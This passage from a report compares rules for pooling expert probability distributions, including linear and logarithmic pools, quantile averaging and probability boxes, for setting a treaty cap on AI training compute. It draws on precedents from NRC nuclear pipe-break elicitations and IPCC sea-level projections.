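Palley and Soll introduced another method, pivoting, in 2019. Each panel member gives an estimate and predicts the average of the other members' estimates. Members know the shared evidence but not one another's private evidence, so their predictions lean toward the estimate that the shared evidence supports. The gap between the average estimate and the average prediction shows whether the private evidence supports a higher or lower estimate than the shared evidence does.

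*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) notes that the bias from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows. Its correction is

corrected estimate = 3 × average estimate − 2 × average prediction

Suppose the shared evidence points to 10^29 FLOP, the private evidence averages 10^27, and a large panel gives the two equal weight. The average estimate is then 10^28. Members expect the others to average about 10^28.5, so the formula, applied to the exponents, gives 3 × 28 − 2 × 28.5 = 27, or 10^27 FLOP. This removes the shared evidence entirely, which is right only if the private evidence is accurate on average.

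The practical gains have been modest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that in one of Palley and Soll's studies, on college basketball games, their method reduced error by only about 1% compared with the mean. The method also corrects only the central estimate, not the width of the distribution. The extra question adds little work, so it is worth asking as a check on how much information a panel's members share, but it is too weak a basis for setting a cap.

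### Mapping the evidence

The most direct remedy for double counting is an evidence map, a table with a row for each source, a column for each dataset or assumption, and a mark wherever a source relies on one. The column for Cotra's anchors would have marks for Bio Anchors, her personal forecast and Davidson's model. The column for image-recognition efficiency would have marks for Bio Anchors and the tournament forecasts.

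The map should record particular items, because pairwise summaries of overlap between sources lose information. Tammet and colleagues give an example with three arguments for one conclusion. The first and second share a premise, and the second and third share a different one. The probability that at least one argument holds is 89.8%, but combining the arguments two at a time gives 83.2%, even when the analyst knows the overlap within each pair.

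A map shows where sources overlap but not how much the overlap matters. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (van Enk, 2023) says that even information theory has no agreed definition of the information that two sources share. The analyst can still test each column by changing its shared input in every marked source at once. For example, raising algorithmic progress from 30% to 200% a year in both Cotra's and Davidson's models would lower both estimates.

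Climate science offers a precedent in its estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming caused by doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined three lines of evidence: the physics of processes such as cloud formation, warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. They multiplied the likelihoods and applied one prior, which gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. They also examined how the lines might depend on one another, repeated the calculation under other assumptions, and gave a more cautious 66% range of 2.3 to 4.5 °C.

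They had much better reason to multiply than an analyst of onset compute does, because thermometers and ancient sediments provide physically separate data. Their procedure is still worth copying, especially the single prior and the wider range for doubtful assumptions.

### When nobody knows the overlap

Engineers who combine sensor readings often do not know how the sensors' errors are related. Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997, is designed to combine such readings without overstating the precision of the result. For normal distributions, it uses the same formula as the logarithmic pool with weights that add up to one.

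Tammet and colleagues illustrate the idea with an AI model that failed 12 of 20 tasks in one test and 18 of 20 in another. Multiplying the two distributions treats this as 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is right only if no task appeared in both tests. The logarithmic pool treats it as 15 failures in 20, which wastes evidence if the tasks were all different but does not count any task twice.

If the sources are normal and none understates its own error, the logarithmic pool is guaranteed not to be too narrow, whatever the correlations. In the running example, the error in the pool's mean would be largest if all three sources' errors were perfectly correlated, when it would have a standard deviation of (4 × 3 + 36 × 1 + 9 × 2)/49, or 1.35. The logarithmic pool has a standard deviation of 1.48, so it is wide enough even in that case. The multiplicative pool has a standard deviation of 0.86,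 which would be too narrow.

Engineers usually choose the weights that make the result as narrow as possible. When only one quantity is being estimated, that choice puts all the weight on the narrowest source, here the trend extrapolation. The guarantee holds for any weights that add up to one, so an analyst can use equal weights instead and avoid relying on one source.

The condition about stated errors is much harder to meet. Cotra and Davidson both left out most of the uncertainty about algorithmic progress, and covariance intersection would not have corrected that. The analyst has to add an omitted error of this kind after pooling, because averaging does not reduce an error that all the sources share. If the three sources in the running example had all left out a common error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, adding it would lower the 5% point from 1.4 × 10^25 to about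 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the logarithmic pool, and from 1.5 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the multiplicative pool.

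## What each pooling rule does to the lower tail and to the cap

The four averaging rules produce different caps from the same sources, even if an analyst counts each piece of evidence only once. The table gives their results for the running example with equal weights. At a 5% tolerance, all four caps are below the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP that she would get by treating the sources as independent.

| Rule | Probability of onset below 10^25 FLOP | Cap at 5% tolerance | Cap at 1% | Cap at 0.1% |
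|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.3% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.0% | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Quantile averaging | 2.3% | 5.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^22 |

At a 5% tolerance, the logarithmic pool gives the strictest cap, and quantile averaging gives the loosest, 3.6 times higher. At 1%, the linear pool is strictest and the geometric mean of odds is loosest. At 0.1%, the logarithmic pool's cap is more than four times the linear pool's.

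The order changes because the pooled distributions have different means and their tails thin at different rates. The logarithmic pool has a mean of 27.59 and a standard deviation of 1.48, while quantile averaging has a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 2. Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 1% lowers the cap by 1.0 orders of magnitude under the logarithmic pool and by 1.4 under quantile averaging, which narrows the gap between them. The two caps are equal at a tolerance of about 0.3%, and below that quantile averaging gives the lower cap.

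The panel accounts for more of the linear pool's lower tail as the tolerance shrinks. At the 5% cap, the panel supplies 60% of the probability in the tail and the trend extrapolation 31%. At the 1% cap, the panel supplies 81% and the trend 5%, because the trend's narrow distribution has almost no probability that low. The linear and logarithmic caps cross at a tolerance of about 1.4%, so which rule is more cautious depends on the tolerance.

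### What controls the tail under each rule

The linear pool adds up terms that are never negative, so its total can't be smaller than any one of them:

F(x) ≥ wₖFₖ(x) for every source k

If a source has a third of the weight and gives 15% to onset below some level, the pool gives at least 5% to onset below that level. For the same reason, the cap at tolerance t can be no higher than any source's quantile at t/wₖ, where wₖ is that source's weight. The cap also can't be lower than the lowest of the sources' quantiles at t. In the running example, the panel has a third of the weight and the lowest 1% point, 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Its 3% point is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the pool's cap at 1% has to lie between the two. An analyst can use these bounds to check a published cap without computing the pool.

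The widest source dominates the linear pool's lower tail at small enough tolerances, but these can be extremely small. The anchor model is wider than the panel, but its mean is four orders of magnitude higher, so its lower tail is thicker than the panel's only below 10^20 FLOP, where the probability of onset is about 0.003% under each source. At any tolerance a treaty is likely to use, a source with both a wide distribution and a fairly low mean has the most influence.

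The logarithmic pool of normal sources is itself normal, so its cap is

log10(cap) = pooled mean + z(t) ÷ √(average precision)

The average precision is at least any one source's weight times its precision. The pool's standard deviation is therefore at most σₖ/√wₖ for every source k. For example, a source with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a third of the weight keeps the pool's standard deviation below 0.87, however uncertain the other sources are.

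A similar result holds for many other distributions. De Carvalho and colleagues show that the logarithmic pool of log-concave densities is also log-concave, so its tails thin at least exponentially. If a source with a much heavier tail is combined with a normal one, the linear pool keeps a share of the heavy tail. In the logarithmic pool, multiplying by the normal density makes that tail thin almost as fast as the normal one.

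The geometric mean of odds gives a lower probability than the linear pool wherever every source gives less than one half, unless they all agree. This is because the curve of probability against log-odds bends upward below one half, so a straight line between two points on that part lies above the curve. The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives a point on the line, while the geometric mean of odds averages the log-odds, which gives a point on the curve. In the running example, for any compute level under 10^27 FLOP, all three sources give a probability of less than one half that onset lies below it. Switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean of odds therefore raises the cap at every tolerance shown in the table.

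Far into the lower tail, the density thins at about the same rate under the geometric mean of odds as under the logarithmic pool, because both rules average logarithms. But the logarithmic pool also has to rescale its density to total one, which multiplies the density by 1.87 in the running example, so its tail is thicker and its caps are lower than under the geometric mean of odds.

Under quantile averaging, the cap in FLOP is the weighted geometric mean of the caps that the sources would give on their own. With three equally weighted sources, a tenfold rise in one source's cap roughly doubles the pooled cap. That makes the rule easy to predict, but a very high cap from one source can offset a low one from another.

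### One overconfident fit

The pooling rules give fairly similar caps in the running example, but a small change to the sources moves the caps much further apart. Suppose the trend's modeller refits the line and reports a mean of 28.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the panel lowers its mean to 27, and the anchor model stays the same.

| Rule | Probability of onset below 10^25 FLOP | Cap at 5% tolerance | Same cap if the trend's standard deviation is 2 |
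|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.6% | 7.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.001% | 1.4 × 10^27 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.001% | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Quantile averaging | 1.2% | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The logarithmic pool's cap is now almost 200 times looser than the linear pool's. At a 1% tolerance, the logarithmic pool's cap is 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP and the linear pool's is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a ratio of about 2,400. The panel gives a 16% probability of onset below 10^25 FLOP, but the logarithmic pool reduces this to about one in 80,000. Williams and colleagues warn that logarithmic pooling can ignore large parts of the distributions that most experts gave, as it does here.

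The last column shows that the logarithmic pool's cap is high because the trend's distribution is narrow. Raising the trend's standard deviation from 0.5 to 2, with the same mean, lowers that cap by a factor of about 180 and brings all four caps within a factor of about five of each other. Without the trend, the anchor model and the panel give a logarithmic cap of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so adding the trend raises it about 300-fold.

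Adding the trend to the linear pool raised the cap only threefold, from 2.4 × 10^24 to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The linear rule limits how far a source can raise the cap. If a source with weight w puts no probability in the lower tail, the others must supply the whole tolerance t from the remaining weight, so the cap rises to the t/(1 − w) quantile of their pool. With a weight of one third and a tolerance of 5%, that is the 7.5% quantile. The geometric rules have no such limit. The trend gives onset below 10^25 FLOP a probability of roughly one in 800 billion, and even the cube root of that reduces the pooled odds by a factor of about 9,000.

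A single very low probability should sometimes have a large effect on the pooled estimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has an example with three beds, one of which has a monster under it. One person looks under Bed 1, another looks under Bed 2, and neither sees anything. Each person then splits nearly all their probability between the two beds they didn't check. The logarithmic pool gives Bed 3 a probability of 94.6%, which is far more sensible than the linear pool's 49.98%.

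But both people in the example looked, whereas a fitted curve may give very low probabilities only because of its assumed shape. Before using either geometric rule, an analyst should find out what each source's lowest probabilities are based on. If she can't, she should widen that source's distribution or use the linear pool.

### Weights, spreads and rules compared

In the running example, the weights affect the cap less than the trend's stated uncertainty does, though much of the effort in pooling goes into choosing weights. The table gives caps at a 5% tolerance, in units of 10^25 FLOP. The second row shows the range of caps when each source's weight in turn is raised from a third to a half and the rest is split equally between the other two. The third row shows the caps when the trend's standard deviation is halved or doubled.

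| Version | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Geometric mean of odds | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| One source has half the weight | 1.4–3.1 | 1.2–1.6 | 2.3–6.2 | 2.9–11 |
| Trend's standard deviation is 0.5 or 2 | 0.31–5.2 | 0.47–6.6 | 1.1–11 | 1.5–9.6 |

Changing the weights moves the cap by a factor of 1.4 to 3.9, depending on the rule. Changing the rule moves it by a factor of 3.6. Changing the trend's spread moves it by a factor of 7 under quantile averaging and 17 under the linear pool. In every column, the narrower trend gives the looser cap.

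These comparisons depend on the size of the changes, which here means halving or doubling a standard deviation. A modeller could easily double a trend's spread just by including the uncertainties that such fits usually leave out.

The logarithmic pool's cap looks insensitive to the weights, partly because two effects cancel. Giving the trend half the weight lowers the pool's mean to 27.34, which would tighten the cap, but also narrows its standard deviation to 1.30, which loosens it. An analyst who distrusts a source's spread should change the spread itself, because lowering the source's weight may not correct the cap enough. In the case with the overconfident fit, putting only a tenth of the weight on the trend still gives a logarithmic cap of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 30 times the linear pool's cap with equal weights.

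Reading a safety limit from pooled expert tails has a precedent in nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know how often pipes of various sizes break in nuclear power plants, to decide how large a break a plant's emergency cooling must be designed to handle under the strictest rules. Large breaks are too rare to count, so for the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), interviewers asked 12 specialists for low, middle and high values for the factors that contribute to breaks. Analysts then turned each person's answers into a distribution for the yearly frequency of breaks above each size.

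The NRC's main method separately took the geometric means of the specialists' 5% points, medians and 95% points, which this report calls quantile averaging on a log scale. The alternatives included the arithmetic mean of the specialists' estimates and a "mixture distribution", which is the linear pool. The choice of method affected the results more than anything else the NRC varied. Arithmetic means of the specialists' mean frequencies were up to 100 times higher than geometric means for one type of reactor, and up to about 30 times higher for the other.

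Correcting overconfidence had a much smaller effect. The analysts widened the distributions of specialists who stated less uncertainty than was typical of the panel, which raised the group's mean and 95% estimates by a factor of about two at most. With 12 specialists and quantile averaging, correcting one person's spread can move the result only a little, whereas in the running example the trend's spread mattered more than the pooling rule. The adjustment was also mild, because it widened the overconfident specialists' distributions only to the panel's average. The NRC found that widening everyone's distribution could raise the estimates much more, but judged such large increases unsupportable.

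The study is therefore good evidence that the pooling rule can have the largest effect on a real safety limit, but weaker evidence that overconfidence can't. A later NRC update, which draws on operating experience up to mid-2024, keeps the study's rule and takes the geometric mean of the original specialists' results as its target.

### Should the cost of an error affect the pooling?

A cap set too high could lead to a catastrophe, while one set too low would forbid useful AI. If the first mistake is far worse, one could choose a pooling rule that keeps more probability in the lower tail, or choose the rule for accuracy alone and let the difference in harm determine only the tolerance.

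Toby Ord's objection to averaging log-odds, with its gamble for 500, supports the first view, since he argued that the right average depends on how the probability will be used. A mathematical argument also supports it. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that each scoring rule has a matching pooling rule. An analyst who knows how she will be scored can use the matching rule to guarantee the largest possible improvement over trusting one source at random. The match is the average of log-odds for the log score and the plain average for the Brier score.

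Suppose two sources give probabilities of 10% and 30% that onset falls below a proposed cap. Under the Brier score, a randomly chosen source has an expected penalty of 0.65 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't. The plain average, 20%, has penalties of 0.64 and 0.04, an improvement of 0.01 in either case. Under the log score, averaging the log-odds gives the largest guaranteed improvement. The result is 17.9%, which scores 0.034 better than the expected score of a randomly chosen source in either case.

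Scoring rules also differ in how much weight they give to different decisions. Tammet and colleagues show that a proper score is equivalent to a weighted sum of the losses from decisions at every possible probability threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score's weight is proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), where c is the threshold, so it gives a 1% threshold about 25 times as much weight as a 50% threshold. A treaty body with a tolerance of 1% cares about low thresholds, which carry little of the Brier score's total weight. On this view, it has a reason to prefer the pooling rule that matches the log score.

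However, this argument leads to the wrong kind of caution, because under the rule that matches the log score, an overconfident trend almost erased the lower tail. The guarantee is only that the pool improves on a randomly chosen source, which is a low standard, and the pooled probability could still be far from the truth.

Tammet and colleagues also give the best argument for keeping costs out of the pooling. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above C/L. Whatever that ratio is, no forecast does better on average than the true probability given the available evidence. A cautious person and a bold one should therefore want the same number, even if they act on it differently. In one of their simulations, where two sources had independent evidence and the precaution cost a fifth of the loss, multiplying the odds was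 the correct rule. Its average avoidable cost was 0.165, compared with 0.182 for an averaging rule.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* opens with an example that suggests a similar division of labour. A meteorologist consults several weather models about a hurricane, and a governor decides whether to evacuate Miami. If the meteorologist raises the probability because a missed evacuation would be terrible, and the governor then uses a low threshold for the same reason, they have counted the harm twice. A treaty body could easily make the same mistake. In the case with the overconfident fit, moving from a 5% to a 1% tolerance lowers the logarithmic pool's cap from 1.4 × 10^27 to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Also switching to the linear pool out of caution lowers the cap further, to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

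Nobody knows which pooling rule is right for onset compute, and choosing the wrong one could do much more harm in one direction than in the other. If the danger is 20 times as harmful as forbidding the training runs in question, a treaty body should tolerate at most a 5% probability of onset. With the overconfident fit, the linear pool gives an 18.3% probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP and the logarithmic pool gives 3.5%, so the body would forbid runs of that size under the linear pool and allow them under the logarithmic pool. Suppose forbidding them causes a loss of 1 unit. If the linear pool is right but the body follows the logarithmic pool, its expected loss is 20 × 0.183, or 3.7 units, which is 2.7 more than if it had forbidden the runs. If the logarithmic pool is right but the body follows the linear pool, it loses 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.7, which leaves it 0.3 units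 worse off.

The analyst can handle this with probabilities alone, without letting costs decide between the rules. She assigns a credence to each rule's assumptions and averages the rules' probabilities, weighted by those credences. If she gives the linear pool's assumptions a credence of just over 10%, the averaged probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP is already above 5%, and the body should forbid the runs. With a credence of one half for each rule, the cap at 5% is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about one-twentieth of the logarithmic pool's cap. The tolerance already accounts for the expected losses, and a critic can dispute the credence and the tolerance separately.

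The consequences of a wrong cap can still reasonably affect how much effort goes into each part of the estimate. A body that will set its cap at the 1% point should spend its time on why each source gives the lower tail the probability it does, even if it then examines the medians less carefully.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to recommend one set of estimates for every use, because the choice had to depend on the purpose and context of the decision. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had objected in a December 2004 letter that leaving the choice to people unfamiliar with expert elicitation placed "an extraordinary burden" on them (NRC, 2004). In the final study, the NRC acknowledged the burden but held that users were best placed to judge what suited their applications.

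The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted in *Revised Draft NUREG Report* (2005) that the geometric method was less conservative than the linear pool used in two earlier studies. It suggested choosing a break size larger than any that the sensitivity analyses gave for a frequency of once in 100,000 years, or justifying a smaller one. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the experts' judgments indicated a break 4 to 7 inches across for pressurized-water reactors. The proposed limit was the size of the largest pipe attached to the reactor's main coolant system.

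For training compute, the equivalent would be a cap below the lowest one that any of the rules gives. That is a defensible way to be cautious, but it makes the effective tolerance depend on which rules are on the list. A treaty body would do better to agree on its rule and tolerance before anyone calculates the caps. Otherwise, a delegation that wants a cap of 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^25 can argue for a pooling rule that gives the higher cap without saying how much risk it would accept.

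## Reporting a range instead of one distribution

Agreeing on a pooling rule in advance stops delegations from picking whichever rule suits them, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. A treaty body could instead publish a range of probabilities for each level of compute, without pooling the estimates.

### The case against a single curve

A pooled number doesn't show whether the sources agree. At 10^25 FLOP, the linear pool in the running example gives 3.3%, and it would give the same figure if all three sources had given exactly 3.3%. In that case, negotiators could go straight to discussing their tolerance. But if one source gives 1.0% and another 6.7%, they need to find out why before relying on any figure in between.

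Pooling can also centre an estimate on a value that is not central in any source, as quantile averaging does in the running example. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) describes a starker case. For 2300 under very high emissions, a model in which Antarctic ice cliffs collapse gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. Averaging the midpoints gives about 8.4 metres, which is outside both ranges.

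A single curve also makes a choice of method look like a finding about AI. A reader who sees "a 5% chance of onset below 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP" is unlikely to guess that other rules would have put that point between 1.4 × 10^25 and 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, a paper on climate policy, Keith (1996) argued more broadly that difficulty in combining opinions is a "warning flag", and that analysts should respond by looking for another kind of policy analysis instead of a better formula. He thought they too often work as if for a benevolent world dictator who wants one cost-benefit calculation covering everything, which requires combined opinions. A compute treaty has no such dictator, and its delegations differ in what they fear and what they would lose. They may be able to settle narrower questions without agreeing on a distribution.

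### Sets of distributions and probability boxes

Imprecise probability is the study of uncertainty that a single distribution does not represent well. The simplest way to apply it here is to keep the distributions from all three sources as a set. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest. For onset below 10^25 FLOP, these are 1.0% and 6.7%.

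Elkin and Pettigrew explain these limits as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if onset is below 10^25 FLOP. A group that uses the set would buy the ticket for up to $1.00 and sell it for $6.70 or more, and no source would expect to lose from either trade. The group is not committed to buying or selling at prices between those two.

A larger set also includes every linear pool of the sources, whatever the weights. The philosopher Isaac Levi favoured this set because he thought no single compromise was uniquely rational, so a group should suspend judgment among all of them. Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana studied it systematically in 2018. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) describes work holding that imprecise probabilities model rational consensus better than a single distribution does.

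Both sets have two properties that conflict in ordinary pooling: updating before or after combining gives the same result, and the group's range for an event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event. For example, after safe runs up to 10^26 FLOP, the range for the probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP is 2.6% to 40.6% in either order.

The larger set fails only one of the eight requirements that Elkin and Pettigrew compare, which concerns independent events. Suppose two sources each treat the onsets of two capabilities as independent. One gives each capability a 10% chance of appearing below some level, and the other gives each 50%. An equal mixture gives 30% for each and 13% for both, although independence would require 9%. The set of original sources alone has no such mixtures and meets all eight.

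A probability box, or p-box, summarizes a set by its lowest and highest cumulative probabilities at each level of compute:

lower edge L(x) = the smallest of F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x)

upper edge U(x) = the largest of F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x)

| Onset below | Lower edge | Source of lower edge | Upper edge | Source of upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.1% | Trend | 2.3% | Panel |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.0% | Anchor model | 6.7% | Panel |
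| 10^26 FLOP | 2.3% | Anchor model | 15.9% | Panel and trend |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.8% | Anchor model | 50% | Trend |
| 10^28 FLOP | 9.1% | Anchor model | 84.1% | Trend |

The box needs no weights, and entering the same source twice does not change it. However, updating it later requires each source's full distribution, not only the edges. For example, after a safe run of 10^25 FLOP, the trend gives a 48.8% chance of onset below 10^27. A reader who had only the upper edge and updated it as if it were one source's distribution would get 46.4%. Elkin and Pettigrew likewise recommend keeping the whole set of distributions, because different sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities.

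A box measures disagreement among the sources, which is only part of the uncertainty. It leaves out any error they all share, and it may be narrow only because one source copied another. If the sources have independent evidence, the right answer can lie outside the box, as the multiplicative pool's 0.12% for onset below 10^25 FLOP does.

### Choosing a cap from a box

The treaty body can decide without pooling the sources by minimizing the worst-case expected loss. It calculates each option's expected loss under every source, then picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest.

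Suppose again that forbidding runs of a given size brings a loss of 1 unit and the danger a loss of 20. Allowing runs of 10^25 FLOP has an expected loss of 0.2 units under the anchor model, 0.5 under the trend and 1.3 under the panel. The highest of these is more than 1, so the body forbids the runs. Under the linear pool the expected loss would be 0.7, and the body would allow them. Applied at every level of compute, the worst-case rule gives the same cap as the panel alone, 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, where the upper edge of the range reaches 5%.

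One objection to the worst-case cap is that the most alarming source always sets it. Adding a fourth source with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 3 would lower the cap by a factor of more than 4,000, to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, however little weight anyone gives that source. The linear pool's cap would drop to 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP if all four sources had equal weight, but only to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the new one had a weight of 2%.

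Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an expert who knows the group will report a range can submit an extreme figure and stretch it to about 1% to 99%. They see no settled way to give such an expert less influence. The body could exclude unreliable sources, but it would still be choosing weights, since each source would get either zero or full weight.

A less extreme rule is to minimize the worst-case regret, where an option's regret under a given source is its loss minus the best option's loss. At 10^25 FLOP, the largest regret from allowing the runs is 0.3 units, under the panel, and the largest from forbidding them is 0.8, under the anchor model, so a body using this rule would allow them. If the costs were the same at every compute level, its cap would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the linear pool's. The cap would still depend only on the two most extreme sources at each level.

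Another rule averages the two edges of the box, with a weight that reflects how much the decision maker dislikes not knowing which source is right. Weighting the two edges' 5% points equally, on the log scale, gives a cap of 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is higher than the cap from any of the four pooling rules, although analysts call equal weighting "ambiguity-neutral". Putting three quarters of the weight on the more alarming edge gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. These weights are no easier to justify than weights on the sources.

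The box is more useful for finding common ground, as Keith's argument suggests. At a 5% tolerance, every source in the example supports allowing runs below 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP and forbidding runs above 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Negotiators could agree on both immediately and spend their time on the about 2.4 orders of magnitude in between.

### Bounds from a single model

Karnofsky treats Bio Anchors as a way to rule out extreme views and does not think it can identify the most likely date. He contrasts it with climate models, which in his understanding try to include every major influence on temperature. Bio Anchors leaves out factors he considers almost certain to matter. For example, suitable training data and environments may be very hard to create, or a breakthrough may remove the need for so much trial and error.

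He therefore gives a range of probabilities that he could imagine someone defending:

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The upper limit for 2036 is the most out of date. A forecaster whose median is now around 2030, which is near the early end of current opinion, puts the probability by 2036 above 50%.

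Karnofsky's main reason for expecting transformative AI by 2060 is that developers could by then afford the largest training runs anyone could plausibly need. This supports an upper limit on the compute required, but setting a cap requires evidence for a lower limit, below which AI is unlikely to become dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that a breakthrough could make much smaller runs sufficient.

In the running example, an analyst who shared his view would treat the anchor model's curve as a minimum. The probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP would then be at least 4.8%, and she would need other evidence to determine how much higher it is. This is a good argument against the claim that the danger is negligible at 10^27 FLOP, but it cannot show that any cap is safe. She might therefore leave the anchor model out of the linear pool, which would lower the cap at 5% from 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25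 FLOP. Evidence for a lower limit on the compute at onset has to come from other sources, mainly well-tested training runs that proved safe.

### How sea-level projections report disagreement

Climate scientists have already had to publish rival distributions for policymakers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change identified the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets as the main source of uncertainty about sea level after 2050. Its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report projected their melting with several methods and combined the results in p-boxes.

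Kopp and colleagues explain that the IPCC had four projections. It had medium confidence in two, which came from groups of ice-sheet models. It had low confidence in the other two, which covered processes that scientists understand less well. One of these used a single Antarctic model with collapsing ice cliffs, and the other used structured expert judgment. The IPCC therefore built a narrower box from the medium-confidence projections and a wider one from all four.

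For the narrower box, the IPCC reported a "likely" range from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile among the box's distributions. Each distribution gives that range a probability of at least 66%. The same calculation for onset compute gives a range from about 10^26 to 10^35 FLOP, which represents the uncertainty fairly but is of little help in choosing a cap.

Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise*, compare the IPCC's figures with a pooled projection of their own. The table shows the rise by 2100 under very high emissions:

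| Projection | 17th to 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, medium confidence | 0.6–1.0 m | not assessed |
| IPCC, low confidence | 0.6–1.6 m | 2.3 m |
| Grandey and colleagues' fusion | 0.6–0.9 m | 1.9 m |

The probability of a rise above one metre ranges from 2% to 51% across the four projections, and the fusion gives 16%. A planner who saw only the 16% would not know that such a rise is more likely than not under one of the methods.

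The IPCC separated the two levels of confidence partly because users had overlooked its earlier warnings. The Fifth Assessment Report had given one range, with a caveat that a collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the report's figures without help from an IPCC author. Four treated the "likely" range as having a 90% probability, when the IPCC had meant about two thirds. Four tried to allow for extra Antarctic melting, but only one cited the caveat as the reason.

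The Sixth Assessment therefore put low-confidence projections in its main tables and figures. The Hong Kong Observatory's website kept them separate from the other projections, showing the low-confidence scenario as a grey curve and bar. One website is weak evidence that the new format works, and Kopp and colleagues say its effect on users still needs study.

Sea-level planners can also use a range more easily than a treaty body can. A city can plan for a higher sea level at a power station than at a car park. Kopp and colleagues describe plans that begin with measures few people will regret and add others as the water approaches set levels. A compute treaty could also work in stages, starting with a low cap and raising it after thorough tests at each size. But all developers would still have to obey the same cap at any given time.

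### Why someone will pool anyway

The best reply to the case against pooling is that a treaty needs one number, so if no analyst pools the sources openly, someone will do it informally. Suppose the chair of a negotiation receives only the sources' separate caps at a 5% tolerance, of 5.1 × 10^24, 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. She might take the middle one, which is a pooling rule that ignores how far away the others are. If she averaged the raw figures instead, a method nobody would have defended beforehand, she would get 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 19 times the linear pool's cap, almost entirely because of the anchor model.

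Grandey and colleagues make a similar argument for their fusion. They worry that wide boxes hinder decisions and that users will mistake a box's outer edges for a probability distribution. In the middle of the distribution, their method follows the average of the medium-confidence projections. In the tails, it moves gradually toward the edges of the wider box. They assume that models are more reliable about central outcomes and that the wider box better reflects what could go wrong.

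If an analyst relied on the trend and the panel for the centre of the distribution, the same formula would give a cap of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP at a 5% tolerance, much closer to the panel's cap than to the linear pool's. Relying on those two sources may be right, but she would have to defend it as a judgment about the evidence.

Grandey and colleagues also recommend publishing the box or the separate projections beside the fusion. A treaty body could do the same, with its chosen pool, every source and the results of rival rules in one table:

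| Estimate | Onset below 10^25 FLOP | Cap at 5% tolerance | Cap at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rule: linear pool | 3.3% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Anchor model | 1.0% | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Trend extrapolation | 2.3% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Expert panel | 6.7% | 5.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Range across four pooling rules | 2.3–4.0% | 1.4–5.1 × 10^25 | 1.1–2.6 × 10^24 |

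The rows for the sources are essential because, at a 5% tolerance, the sources' caps differ by a factor of more than 200, while the pooling rules' caps differ by a factor of 3.6. Publishing only the pooling rules' results would make the estimate look far more settled than it is. All the rows should also stay in the main table, since most users of the Fifth Assessment's figures did not act on a caveat printed beside them.
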